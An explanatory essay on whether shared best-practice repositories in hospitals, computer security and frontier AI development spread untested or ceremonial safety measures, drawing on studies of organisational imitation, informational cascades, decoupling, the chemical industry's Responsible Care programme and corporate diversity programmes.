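# When best practice repositories spread ineffective safety rituals

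## What best practice repositories do and how they could spread useless measures

A best practice repository is a shared collection of recommended measures for organisations to copy. It can be a library, registry, guideline, code or standard. Hospitals use them to prevent infections and surgical errors, computer security teams use them to keep intruders out, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write their own. Copying spreads useful measures quickly, but it may spread useless ones just as quickly, because an organisation can copy a measure from a respected peer and never find out whether it prevents any harm.

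One medical example is the *Making Healthcare Safer* series from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which gathers information on practices that could protect patients. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* (Bass, Shekelle and colleagues, 2024) defines a patient safety practice as an intervention, strategy or approach meant to prevent or mitigate the unintended consequences of health care. The expert panel for the second edition "strongly encouraged" a list of such practices, including hand hygiene, checklists before anaesthesia and surgery, and a "Do Not Use" list of hazardous abbreviations. Hospitals have since widely adopted these practices.

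The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes the CIS Critical Security Controls, a prioritised set of actions against the most common attacks on computer networks. IT experts from retail, manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors write the controls based on their own experience defending against attacks.

The AI example is newer and more tentative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, interviewed safety experts at its member firms, held workshops with them and published what they had begun to agree on. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends, for instance, that testers ask a model the same dangerous question in several wordings, because small changes in wording can change the result. The Forum concedes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on.

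All three collections save each organisation from working everything out alone. A small hospital cannot review the research on every surgical precaution. *Perioperative patient safety recommendations*, a review of surgical guidelines, describes advice scattered across international, national and regional documents, which leaves clinicians and managers to decide what comes first. The case for sharing between AI companies is similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists benefits including less duplicated work and a higher "safety floor", meaning that the least careful company does more than it otherwise would.

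The meaning of "best" is less clear. In *Security Best Practices*, Barrera, Bellman and van Oorschot (2022) compared security writers' definitions and found that they disagree. One writer requires that a practice has proved effective in at least one organisation. Another requires only that experts explain it and practitioners adopt it, and a third that practitioners generally accept it as reasonable protection at a reasonable cost. Barrera and colleagues define a best practice as a specific means of achieving a stated outcome, which people judge to be at least as good as the best of the widely considered alternatives. A measure that does nothing could meet even this stricter definition if the alternatives also do nothing.

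The same researchers examined 1,013 pieces of security advice for makers of internet-connected devices, which the UK government had compiled from 69 documents by 49 organisations. By their count, 68% did not describe an action anyone could take, and many of these named a goal instead. Such advice is harder to use, and nobody can test it until someone has decided what following it involves.

### Untested, ineffective and ceremonial practices

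People who call a safety measure useless may mean different things. An untested practice is one that nobody has studied well enough to tell whether it reduces harm. An ineffective practice is one that researchers have studied and found to have no useful effect on the harm it targets. Ceremonial compliance occurs when an organisation adopts a measure in form, to be seen as legitimate, without the measure's intended effect. A safety ritual is a measure that people keep up because performing it shows care or compliance, whether or not it reduces harm.

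Suppose a warehouse association wants to reduce collisions, so it recommends that every forklift driver walk once around the truck before a shift, look for faults and people, and sign a card.

In one version of the story, drivers do the walk carefully and managers sincerely want fewer collisions, but nobody has compared warehouses that use the walk with those that do not. The practice is untested, though it may work very well.

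In another version, researchers randomly choose 200 of 400 similar warehouses to use the walk. Drivers there do it carefully and in good faith for two years, but each group of 200 warehouses records 1,000 collisions. The practice is ineffective, perhaps because most collisions happen at blind corners in the middle of a shift.

Or suppose the trial had instead found that the walk cut collisions by a third. One warehouse then adopts it, but its drivers sign the week's cards in the canteen on Friday because an inspector collects them. That warehouse complies ceremonially with a tested, effective practice. The conditions can also combine, as when drivers sign cards in the canteen for a walk that nobody has tested.

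The difference between "no evidence that it works" and "evidence that it does not work" depends largely on how much information a study yields. A much smaller trial of the walk might record four collisions in the warehouses that use it and five in an equal number that do not. If collisions happen independently, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from nearly 80% fewer collisions to almost three times as many, so a manager would learn almost nothing from it. With 1,000 collisions in each group, the same calculation rules out a change of more than about 9% in either direction, and a manager could fairly conclude that the walk is not worth the drivers' time.

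Researchers have mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence that there is no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. Even if the difference the investigators were looking for was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. They nonetheless declared the treatments equally effective, with a confidence interval that allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. In the paper's second example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached statistical significance, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The weak individual results long delayed recognition of a treatment that saved lives. Martin Burton, writing for the evidence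 network Cochrane UK, reserves the verdict "does not work" for cases where a large body of evidence shows that any effect is trivially small.

Organisations often judge their safety work by process measures, which cannot reveal these problems. A process measure counts how often people perform a step, while an outcome measure counts the harm the step is supposed to prevent. In the warehouse, signed cards are a process measure and collisions are an outcome measure. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* lists the share of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested as a process measure, and the share of patients who died as a result of surgery as an outcome measure. Most publicly reported measures of health care quality are process measures. A decent reason for this is that a patient's outcome depends on many things outside the hospital's control, and the statistical methods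 that correct for them are imperfect. But the warehouse with the canteen signatures has a perfect process score, and so does the one whose drivers faithfully perform a useless walk.

### AI developers and their safety practices

AI developers, also called frontier labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or operate a computer, among many other tasks. The field is small because developing a leading model from scratch is expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

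Before a developer releases a model, its staff usually run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. They also carry out red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer finds faults before others do. The developer adds safeguards, which are technical measures that limit harmful behaviour or use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering out certain answers. It then publishes a system card, a report that describes the model, its tests and its precautions. After release, it may monitor use, close criminals' accounts and pay outsiders who report weaknesses.

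A safety framework ties several of these activities together in a published policy that states which capabilities will trigger which precautions. A typical commitment is to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Most of what outsiders can easily count is whether a developer completed a step, such as running the evaluation, holding the red-teaming exercise or issuing the card. These counts don't show how many attacks or accidents the work prevented. Disclosure can become ceremonial too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, lists traceability and transparency among the practices that organisations can undermine through symbolic compliance.

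### The argument in four premises

The worry about shared AI safety practices can be put as an argument:

1. Under uncertainty, organisations copy peers they respect.
2. A repository makes copying cheaper and lends authority to what it lists.
3. Where harm is rare or hard to trace, failure does not remove a practice from the list.
4. AI safety is such a field: developers are unsure what works, and many of the harms they fear are rare or hard to trace.

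Therefore, a repository of AI safety practices will spread useless measures unless its makers build it to prevent this.

Premise 1 concerns imitation, one of three pressures to conform that sociologists have described. Imitation is often sensible, because a manager who cannot tell which measure works can at least see what admired organisations do. *Quality of care*, an article on hospital improvement, describes how one hospital reports success with a five-step method for getting staff to clean their hands, the method becomes a "best practice", and everyone expects other hospitals to deploy it identically and benefit to the same degree. Some evidence counts against the premise. Bengio and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks differ considerably in their thresholds and in the precautions these trigger, which simple copying would not easily explain.

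Under premise 2, copying from a list saves a firm the search for alternatives and gives it an authority to cite when an auditor, a customer or a court asks it to justify its practices. Several legal and regulatory frameworks refer to the CIS Controls, for example, so adopting a control can help a firm justify itself even if the control never stops an attack. A listing may still be evidence that a control works, since CIS states that it selects, drops and prioritises controls using data and knowledge of attackers' behaviour.

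The third premise matters most, as a simple example shows. If a harm strikes an organisation once in 50 years on average, the chance of ten years without an incident is about 82% with a useless measure and about 90% with one that halves the risk. Ten years without an incident are therefore almost as likely with the useless measure as with the good one, so a safety manager can learn very little from them about whether a measure works. Data from many organisations may provide better evidence. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) brought together 18 studies, many of them based on insurers' claims data, that compare security controls with incidents across large numbers of firms.

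On premise 4, Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. They add that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, and that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how well current practices reduce risk. Periods without incidents can also mislead. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each time a generation of models is released without catastrophe, developers implicitly extend what they regard as safe for the next one, even as capabilities rise. Premise 4 fits some AI harms badly. Harms from AI-generated media, for instance, are already well documented, and a measure against them can fail visibly.

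The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the premises, that some of the measures entering the list do not work. How much this matters depends on how quickly evaluators find them. Suppose a new repository lists 40 practices, ten of them useless. If evaluators find and remove half of the remaining useless ones each year, fewer than one is left on average after five years. If they remove one in twenty each year, between seven and eight are left, and by then most of the field may have adopted them.

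A useless measure usually takes staff time and money that could have gone to something else. *Safe but sound* (Shojania, Duncan and McDonald, 2003) distinguishes hospital practices that seem plain common sense from those that divert a lot of these resources when a hospital adopts them without evidence. But requiring strict proof before listing any measure leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on AI may entrench interventions that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

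## Why organisations copy one another's practices

Premise 1 is that organisations copy peers they respect when they are unsure what works. Sociologists have studied this copying for more than forty years, usually under the name isomorphism, the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble one another. A field is a set of organisations that do similar work, together with their suppliers, customers and regulators. A country's hospitals, for instance, form a field with their insurers and inspectors.

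The standard account is *The iron cage revisited* (1983, republished in a collection in 2000), an article by the American sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts that each had studied an industry whose organisations had once varied a great deal. DiMaggio had looked at performance venues in nineteenth-century New England, which at first put on both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare and later standardised their programmes. Powell had seen family-owned publishers turn into a few standard types as large corporations bought them. DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that, in industries like these, rational people make their organisations more alike as they try to change them.

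### Three pressures to conform

DiMaggio and Powell attributed the growing similarity among organisations to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. They built on Meyer and Rowan's 1977 argument that organisations adopt some structures to gain legitimacy, meaning acceptance as a proper organisation of their kind.

Coercive pressure comes from whoever holds power over an organisation. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, gives the examples of funders that require particular accounting practices before they pay a grant and customers that buy only from suppliers certified to an international standard. A manager can comply with such a demand without believing that the practice works. DiMaggio and Powell expected the pressure to be strongest where an organisation depends on a single source of money or supplies, and in fields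 that deal extensively with the state.

Premise 1 describes mimetic pressure, the pressure to imitate that arises from uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would imitate more when they poorly understand how a method leads to a result, or when their goals are vague. They also expected a field to converge faster if its members can see only a few models to choose from. A best practice repository could strengthen this effect because it reduces many possible measures to a short, visible list.

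Normative pressure works through the professions. People who took the same degree and belong to the same association learn the same idea of proper practice and carry it from one employer to the next. The pressure should therefore grow as organisations rely more on academic credentials in hiring and as their managers spend more time in trade and professional associations. An infection specialist who brings a routine to a new hospital may regard it as a duty. The hospital can adopt the routine without being forced to and without looking at what other hospitals do.

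One organisation can face all of these pressures at once. Harrison describes WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. The station had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, which is a coercive pressure. It was also short of money and unsure what to do, in an industry where staff moved between employers and firms copied one another in uncertain times. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters. An observer could not tell from the new organisation chart alone which pressure had produced it.

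The theory does not explain every case of organisations becoming alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture given forty years after the article, Powell (2023) said that the three pressures matter where the field has a clear structure and competition does little to remove poor performers. Where competition is fierce and performance decides who survives, organisations become alike because the others disappear. Competition often does little to remove organisations with poor safety practices. A warehouse whose fire doors do not work may trade profitably for decades.

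### Evidence from city governments and hospitals

The spread of a practice cannot by itself show that organisations copied it to look respectable. Nearly all warehouses have fire extinguishers, probably because they work. Researchers have therefore compared early adopters with late ones. If a practice solves a problem, organisations with that problem should be the most likely to adopt it at any date. But if late adopters mainly want to look respectable, having the problem should gradually stop predicting who adopts the practice.

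In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) applied this test to civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with formal procedures for hiring and promoting city staff. Where state law required it, cities adopted it quickly, as would be expected under coercive pressure. Elsewhere it spread gradually. Until about 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were dealing with particular local problems. After that, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the remaining cities adopted the reform because it had become what a proper city government was expected to have.

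The pattern fits the theory, but the correlation between cities' needs and adoption could have faded for other reasons. The cities that had not adopted the reform by 1915 may have had more similar needs than the original group, which would make needs less useful for predicting adoption. Late adopters could also have watched the early ones and correctly concluded that the reform was good for any city. Tolbert and Zucker's study cannot rule this out, because it examined which cities adopted the reform without measuring whether the reform improved city government.

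*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study their total quality management (TQM) programmes. TQM is a bundle of management practices for reducing errors and improving performance throughout an organisation, and hospitals could select and alter its parts. Early adopters customised the bundle to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the form that had become normal.

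The researchers also examined the influence of each hospital's alliance partners. According to *Customization or conformity?*, AcaWiki's summary of the study, they expected that having many partners who had adopted TQM would make early adopters conform less and late adopters conform more. Early on, managers can learn from partners how to fit a method to local problems, but once a standard version exists, they mostly learn what other hospitals are doing. The researchers also predicted that closer conformity would go with greater legitimacy and lower efficiency. AcaWiki reports strong support for the framework as a whole.

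This is good evidence that the reasons for adopting a practice can change as it spreads, but it doesn't prove that the standard version of TQM was useless. Early adopters may have had better managers, who would have gained more from almost any method. Efficiency is also a poor measure of patient safety, since a hospital can cut costs without preventing infections. Alexander (2006) later linked quality improvement work in hospitals to better financial and cost performance, so some of what hospitals copied probably had value. Yet Alexander also wrote, nine years after Westphal and colleagues found that late adopters were copying a standard form of TQM, that the effectiveness of these efforts, particularly for organisational performance, "remains to be documented".

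Companies may benefit from a fashionable method even when it does not improve their results. Staw and Epstein (2000) examined large American companies that the press and other reports linked to popular techniques such as quality programmes and teamwork. These companies did not perform better economically than others, but outsiders admired them more and rated their management more highly, and their chief executives earned more. A manager who cared only about reputation and pay would have had good reason to copy such techniques.

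### Copying as a way of learning

Economists explain copying as a way to learn. Other organisations know things that a manager does not, and their decisions reveal some of this knowledge. On this view, a hospital may copy its neighbours even if it doesn't care about appearances, because their choices are evidence that takes little effort to gather. But *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even perfectly rational copying can go wrong.

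Suppose organisations decide one after another whether to adopt a new practice that has an even chance of being useful. Each runs a small private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier organisations decided, but not what their trials found. Suppose also that the practice is in fact useless.

The first organisation relies only on its own trial, so it has a 30% chance of wrongly adopting the practice. The second can infer from this decision what the first trial found. If its own trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two trials conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. If the first organisation adopts, the second therefore has a 65% chance of adopting too, made up of a 30% chance that its own trial is also wrong and a 35% chance that its trial is right but the coin toss favours adoption. If the first rejects, similar arithmetic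 gives the second an 85% chance of rejecting.

If the first two organisations adopted the practice, the third should adopt it even when its own trial finds the practice useless. Its trial cancels out the first organisation's, and the second organisation's adoption still counts slightly in the practice's favour. But since the third would have adopted whatever its trial found, the fourth learns nothing new from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every organisation after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. If the first two organisations make different choices, their trials cancel out and the third decides as if it were the first.

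| Choices of the first two organisations | Chance if the practice is useless | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% | All later organisations reject |
| Both adopt | 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% | All later organisations adopt |
| One adopts, one rejects | 21% | The third organisation starts afresh |

Fresh starts only delay the outcome, so the chance that the field settles on the wrong choice is 19.5 out of 79, or about one in four. By symmetry, a useful practice has the same chance of universal rejection. This figure assumes that organisations settle ties by tossing a coin. If they trust their own trials instead, it falls to about 16%.

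An error rate of one in four is a little better than the 30% of an organisation that relies on its own trial. But if 25 organisations published their tr ​results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. In the cascade, most of that information goes unused because each organisation sees its predecessors' decisions but not the evidence behind them.

A cascade is also much weaker than it looks. An organisation that sees 99 adoptions in a row and understands how they came about should put the chance that the practice is useful at about 75%, the same as after the first two. If a public study that is right nine times out of ten then found the practice useless, that chance would fall to about 25% and every later organisation would reject the practice. Real managers may instead count 99 adoptions as 99 separate endorsements, in which case a single study will hardly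 change their minds.

In both the cascade model and the sociological account, uncertainty leads to imitation, but a careful learner should prefer to copy practices that have produced good results. Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, tested for this in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, looking at which investment bank the buyer chose as its adviser. Buyers might follow frequency, by choosing a bank that many others used, traits, by choosing a bank that companies of a certain kind used, or outcomes, by choosing a bank that seemed to have served its clients well.

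Haunschild found all of these forms of imitation operating independently. Uncertainty increased copying by frequency and some copying by traits, but not copying by outcomes, which occurred only when the outcomes were highly salient. The effect of uncertainty is perhaps the most useful result for premise 1, though choosing a bank is very different from preventing infections. It suggests that organisations under uncertainty copy what is common at least as readily as what respected peers do. It also suggests that they will seldom copy safety measures because of their results, since a good safety measure prevents the events that people would notice.

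### Missing failures and success stories

Even managers who try to learn from results usually see a biased sample of them. Jerker Denrell (2003) pointed out in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that failed organisations tend to disappear, which leaves observers to learn from the survivors. A harmful practice that increases risk can therefore look good.

In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half follow a cautious strategy and earn 5% a year. The other half follow a bold strategy; 50 of them earn 20%, and 50 lose 20% and close. The bold strategy is worse because it earns nothing on average. But a consultant who surveys the firms still in business will find that bold firms earn 20% and cautious ones 5%, and may well recommend the bold strategy to everyone. Collecting more data from survivors would make the consultant more confident in that recommendation.

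A useless safety measure can gain an undeserved reputation when organisations hear only from their most successful peers. Suppose that 80% of hospitals use a bed alarm to prevent falls, and that the alarm has no effect. If a conference invites the ten hospitals with the fewest falls to explain their success, about eight will mention the alarm. The audience does not hear from the ten hospitals with the most falls, about eight of which also use it. Even if every speaker is honest, the audience may wrongly conclude that the alarm prevents falls.

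*In Search of Excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) used computer simulations to study many firms learning from success stories at once. Firms that were doing badly tried what their most successful peers used, and gave it up if the results disappointed them. This was enough to produce waves of adoption and abandonment, even for practices of little or no value. The simulated firms were trying to improve their performance, and the waves arose without any wish to conform. Real management methods have followed similar patterns. Quality circles, for example, small groups of workers who meet to solve production problems, spread quickly through American companies around 1980 and soon fell out of favour.

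Fads decline when they disappoint their adopters, but a useless measure against a rare harm seldom does. If Strang and Macy are right about why fads spread, such a measure could spread in the same way and then stay in use.

### Objections to the theory of conformity

Few studies have tested isomorphism directly, although the theory is widely cited. Boxenbaum and Jonsson observe that most studies assume organisations in a field grow alike, and then ask how some practice spread. Yet organisations that adopt the same widespread practice may remain quite different from one another. Boxenbaum and Jonsson consider it difficult to judge how much support the theory's central claim has, because researchers disagree about which features of organisations should converge and how to measure this.

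The direct tests they review have produced conflicting results. One study of American schools found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the levels closer to teaching. Another, by Kraatz and Zajac (1996), found that the programmes of American colleges became less alike as the field matured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found a high degree of isomorphism among public organisations in the United Kingdom when they measured compliance with the pressures on them, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. This distinction helps with an objection to premise 1 from the previous section, that AI developers' safety frameworks differ too much to be copies. Developers may copy the decision to publish a framework and still write different things in it.

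The three pressures are also hard to separate in data. If a hospital becomes more likely to adopt a checklist as more of its neighbours do, it may be imitating them. But a single insurer may have pressed the whole region to adopt it, the hospitals may employ nurses from the same college, or a persuasive trial may have convinced all of them in the same year. Each explanation would produce the same rise in adoption. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when the insurer made its demand, where the nurses trained and who read the trial. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, researchers have studied imitation the most of the three pressures, and few have studied how the pressures interact.

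Coercion and imitation may interact a good deal. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Edelman's (1992) study of American equal employment laws. The laws made organisations change their structure and later their practice, but organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. When a law is vague, coercion can lead to imitation, because an employer might reasonably look at how others have interpreted it.

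Powell himself criticised the 1983 article in the 2023 lecture, where he imagined reviewing it as a new submission. He remarked that coercive isomorphism sounds like "resource dependence", an existing theory that organisations yield to those who control what they need. He also wanted an equivalent theory of how practices lose their hold, since a new practice may be able to take hold only if an old one goes. This gap matters to anyone worried about useless safety measures, because the theory covers why organisations take up a practice in much more depth than how they drop it.

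In a meta-analysis, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander (2009) found that organisations that conformed tended to do better on both substantive performance, such as financial results, and symbolic measures, such as reputation. This challenges the idea that organisations gain legitimacy by conforming but perform worse as a result, including the prediction of Westphal and colleagues that conforming hospitals would be less efficient. It is also strong evidence against assuming that copied practices are usually empty.

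The association has several possible causes, however. Many common practices probably do work, and well-run organisations may find it easier to conform. Legitimacy can also produce real gains by itself, since a hospital with a good reputation attracts patients and donors. A safety measure that prevents no harm could therefore still improve a hospital's finances. Heugens and Lander's result does not show how well copied safety measures work, which can only be learned by studying the harm itself.

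### How far premise 1 goes

Premise 1 holds if it is limited to the claim that organisations under uncertainty tend to copy common practices and those of respected peers, often for sensible reasons. The use of a measure by 40 hospitals is therefore much weaker evidence that it works than 40 independent judgements would be, because many of the hospitals may have mainly copied one another.

Copying need not make useless practices more common. In the cascade example, organisations that rely on their own trials each adopt a useless practice 30% of the time, and copying reduces the average to about 25%. But copying also makes their mistakes coincide. When organisations judge alone, about seven in ten go without the useless practice, and a researcher can compare their record with that of the adopters. After a wrong cascade, nearly every organisation has adopted the practice, so the researcher has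 few non-adopters left for comparison.

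## Ceremonial compliance and safety rituals

Copying explains how a measure reaches an organisation, but not what the organisation does with it. Staff may carry out the measure carefully, sign the forms without doing the work, or do the work faithfully to no effect. Sociologists have long had an explanation for the second outcome. The third has received attention more recently and is harder to detect and correct.

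### Structures adopted for show

The explanation comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which separates an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, posts, policies and programmes, from what its staff do day to day. Researchers who went into organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings conflicted with older theories, which held that formal structures exist because they coordinate the work. Organisations had to have some other reason for building such elaborate structures.

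Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People in modern societies share firm ideas about which departments, professions and techniques a proper organisation has. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without looking at results, though they may well be true. An organisation that conforms finds it easier to raise money and keep the trust of staff and customers, while one that doesn't looks negligent. In one of their examples, a company needs No Smoking rules and signs to protect itself from charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them.

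But a structure that satisfies outsiders may suit the work badly. A general rule may make little sense for a particular patient, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the structure while staff do the work as circumstances require. Managers set vague goals, collect little information about results and delegate to professionals they do not watch closely. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. That description is dated, since many hospitals now publish figures on deaths and infections.

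Decoupling works only while people trust that everyone is doing their job properly. Inspection threatens this trust, so Meyer and Rowan predicted that decoupled organisations would minimise inspection or make it ceremonial. Boards, accreditors and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this keeps the relationship more stable than checking would. If the prediction is right, premise 3 is stronger than it first appeared. A useless measure is hard to detect when the harm is rare, but organisations may also avoid checking even when the harm is common enough to count.

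Ceremonial compliance doesn't require dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan considered the good faith that ceremony creates "in no way fraudulent", since committed staff often informally solve problems that the formal rules would make worse. They took no position on whether such organisations serve society well overall. They also expected some organisations to decouple their formal rules from their actual work more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a company that makes bad ones will suffer for it, but a school's results are much harder to judge. Protection against rare accidents is probably hard to judge too.

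Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and reports no original data. Boxenbaum and Jonsson remark that researchers gave decoupling limited attention for a long time, although it is one of the theory's core ideas.

### The policy–practice gap and the means–ends gap

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. A policy–practice gap exists when an organisation adopts a measure on paper but does not carry it out, as in the warehouse where drivers signed their safety cards in the canteen. A means–ends gap exists when staff carry out a measure faithfully but it does not achieve its goal, as with the careful forklift walks that did not change the number of collisions.

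Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice while the gap between means and ends was becoming more common and more consequential. Demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies promise. When it is hard to tell whether the promised activity serves its goal, monitoring it makes the organisation more complex, keeps it in constant reform and often diverts resources from its main purpose. Bromley and Powell's view of how common the gaps are is an informed judgement based on a review of existing research, not a count. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, a 2024 study of corporate social responsibility, likewise urges researchers to study what companies' programmes achieve as well as whether companies carry them out.

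Inspectors can close a policy–practice gap by catching drivers who sit in the canteen instead of doing the walk, but they can't make an ineffective walk effective. In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that strict enforcement can even widen the means–ends gap. The argument concerns "opaque" fields, where observers struggle to see what organisations are doing, connect actions with results and measure those results. Wijen's main example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as fair-trade labels, but the paper also lists health care as relatively opaque.

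In an opaque field, a company can easily earn a label without changing anything. Standard setters respond by writing specific, uniform rules, attaching rewards and penalties to them, and teaching all members the same best practices. These steps improve compliance, but a specific rule directs attention to one visible part of a complicated problem, and solving that part may make another worse. A uniform rule will also suit some places badly, and a member who knows a better local solution may have to give it up to stay certified.

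Wijen illustrates this with fair-trade standards that ban child labour outright. Many small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school. A rule that limited children's hours and required employers to provide some schooling might serve the children of very poor families better, but it would be harder to audit.

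The argument is plausible, but Wijen presents it as propositions and does not test them. The child labour example rests on a report by critics. Some studies of sustainability standards have found benefits, while others have found little effect or even harm. Wijen does not expect the problem in more transparent fields such as athletics, where officials can enforce strict drug tests without undermining fair play. Auditing a best practice repository's members more strictly is therefore a good remedy for neglect, but it is risky when nobody knows whether the listed practices work.

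### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

One of the best-known tests of a shared code concerns Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Public confidence in the industry had fallen after several disasters, above all the Union Carbide accident in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far a company had to cut its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which required no outside check and had never expelled a member for falling short.

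In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They compared each facility's emissions of 246 toxic chemicals with those of facilities of its size in the same part of the industry. Facilities had to report these emissions to the US government, and the study gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. By 1996, 160 of the firms were members. They owned about a third of the facilities because most of them were large.

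Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and King and Lenox found no sign that joining made them improve faster. In their firm-level estimates, the average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by less than 2 points among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to comparable facilities. This second result was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they advised caution about claiming that membership made companies worse.

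The comparison could also understate the programme's benefits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have led non-members to improve, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to them. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half during the period, so a member company could have pointed to large, real reductions even though similar companies outside the programme were making them too.

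Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a more negative conclusion in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013), which followed 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because companies choose whether to join the programme, they used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme.

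The programme also had codes on process safety and emergencies, not just pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied serious accidents, such as those that kill a worker or put three in hospital, and their published estimates suggest that membership reduced them. A code can evidently work against one harm but not another, so it makes little sense to call a whole programme effective or ineffective without naming the harm.

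King and Lenox attributed the disappointing emissions results to opportunism, with companies joining for the reputation and then neglecting the work, which would be a policy–practice gap. But they measured emissions, not whether companies followed the codes, so their data do not settle whether this happened. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Such a company would have complied fully without reducing its toxic emissions, which is a means–ends gap.

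### Diversity programmes in American companies

Corporate diversity programmes target a very different problem, but they make a useful comparison because their outcome is easy to count. Medium and large private employers in the United States report the race and sex of their workforce to the government every year. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined these reports for 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted any of seven common programmes. They examined how the shares of white women, black women and black men in management changed after each adoption.

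| Approach | Programmes | What followed in management |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for progress | Affirmative action plans, diversity committees, diversity staff | Significant increases in diversity |
| Reduce managers' bias | Diversity training, rating managers on diversity | No increase in diversity |
| Reduce the isolation of women and minorities | Networking and mentoring | Modest changes |

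White women benefited most from the programmes and black men least. Training, ratings, networking and mentoring worked better in organisations that had made someone responsible for progress. A practice that achieves nothing alone may therefore help as part of a larger effort, and an evaluator who tests it only in isolation could discard it too soon.

The study could not randomly assign programmes to companies, and companies that appoint a diversity manager may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Its category of "management" covers everyone above a first-line supervisor, so the results provide little evidence about who reaches the top. Even so, the evidence was far better than what employers had relied on before. Dobbin and Kalev (2018) report in *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* that 65% of large firms offered diversity training by 2005, after consultants had promoted it as essential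 and company lawyers had recommended it as protection. Such training dates back to the 1970s, and several official bodies and associations had published lists of best practices. Yet in 2006 Kalev and colleagues described their work as the first systematic analysis of whether the programmes worked.

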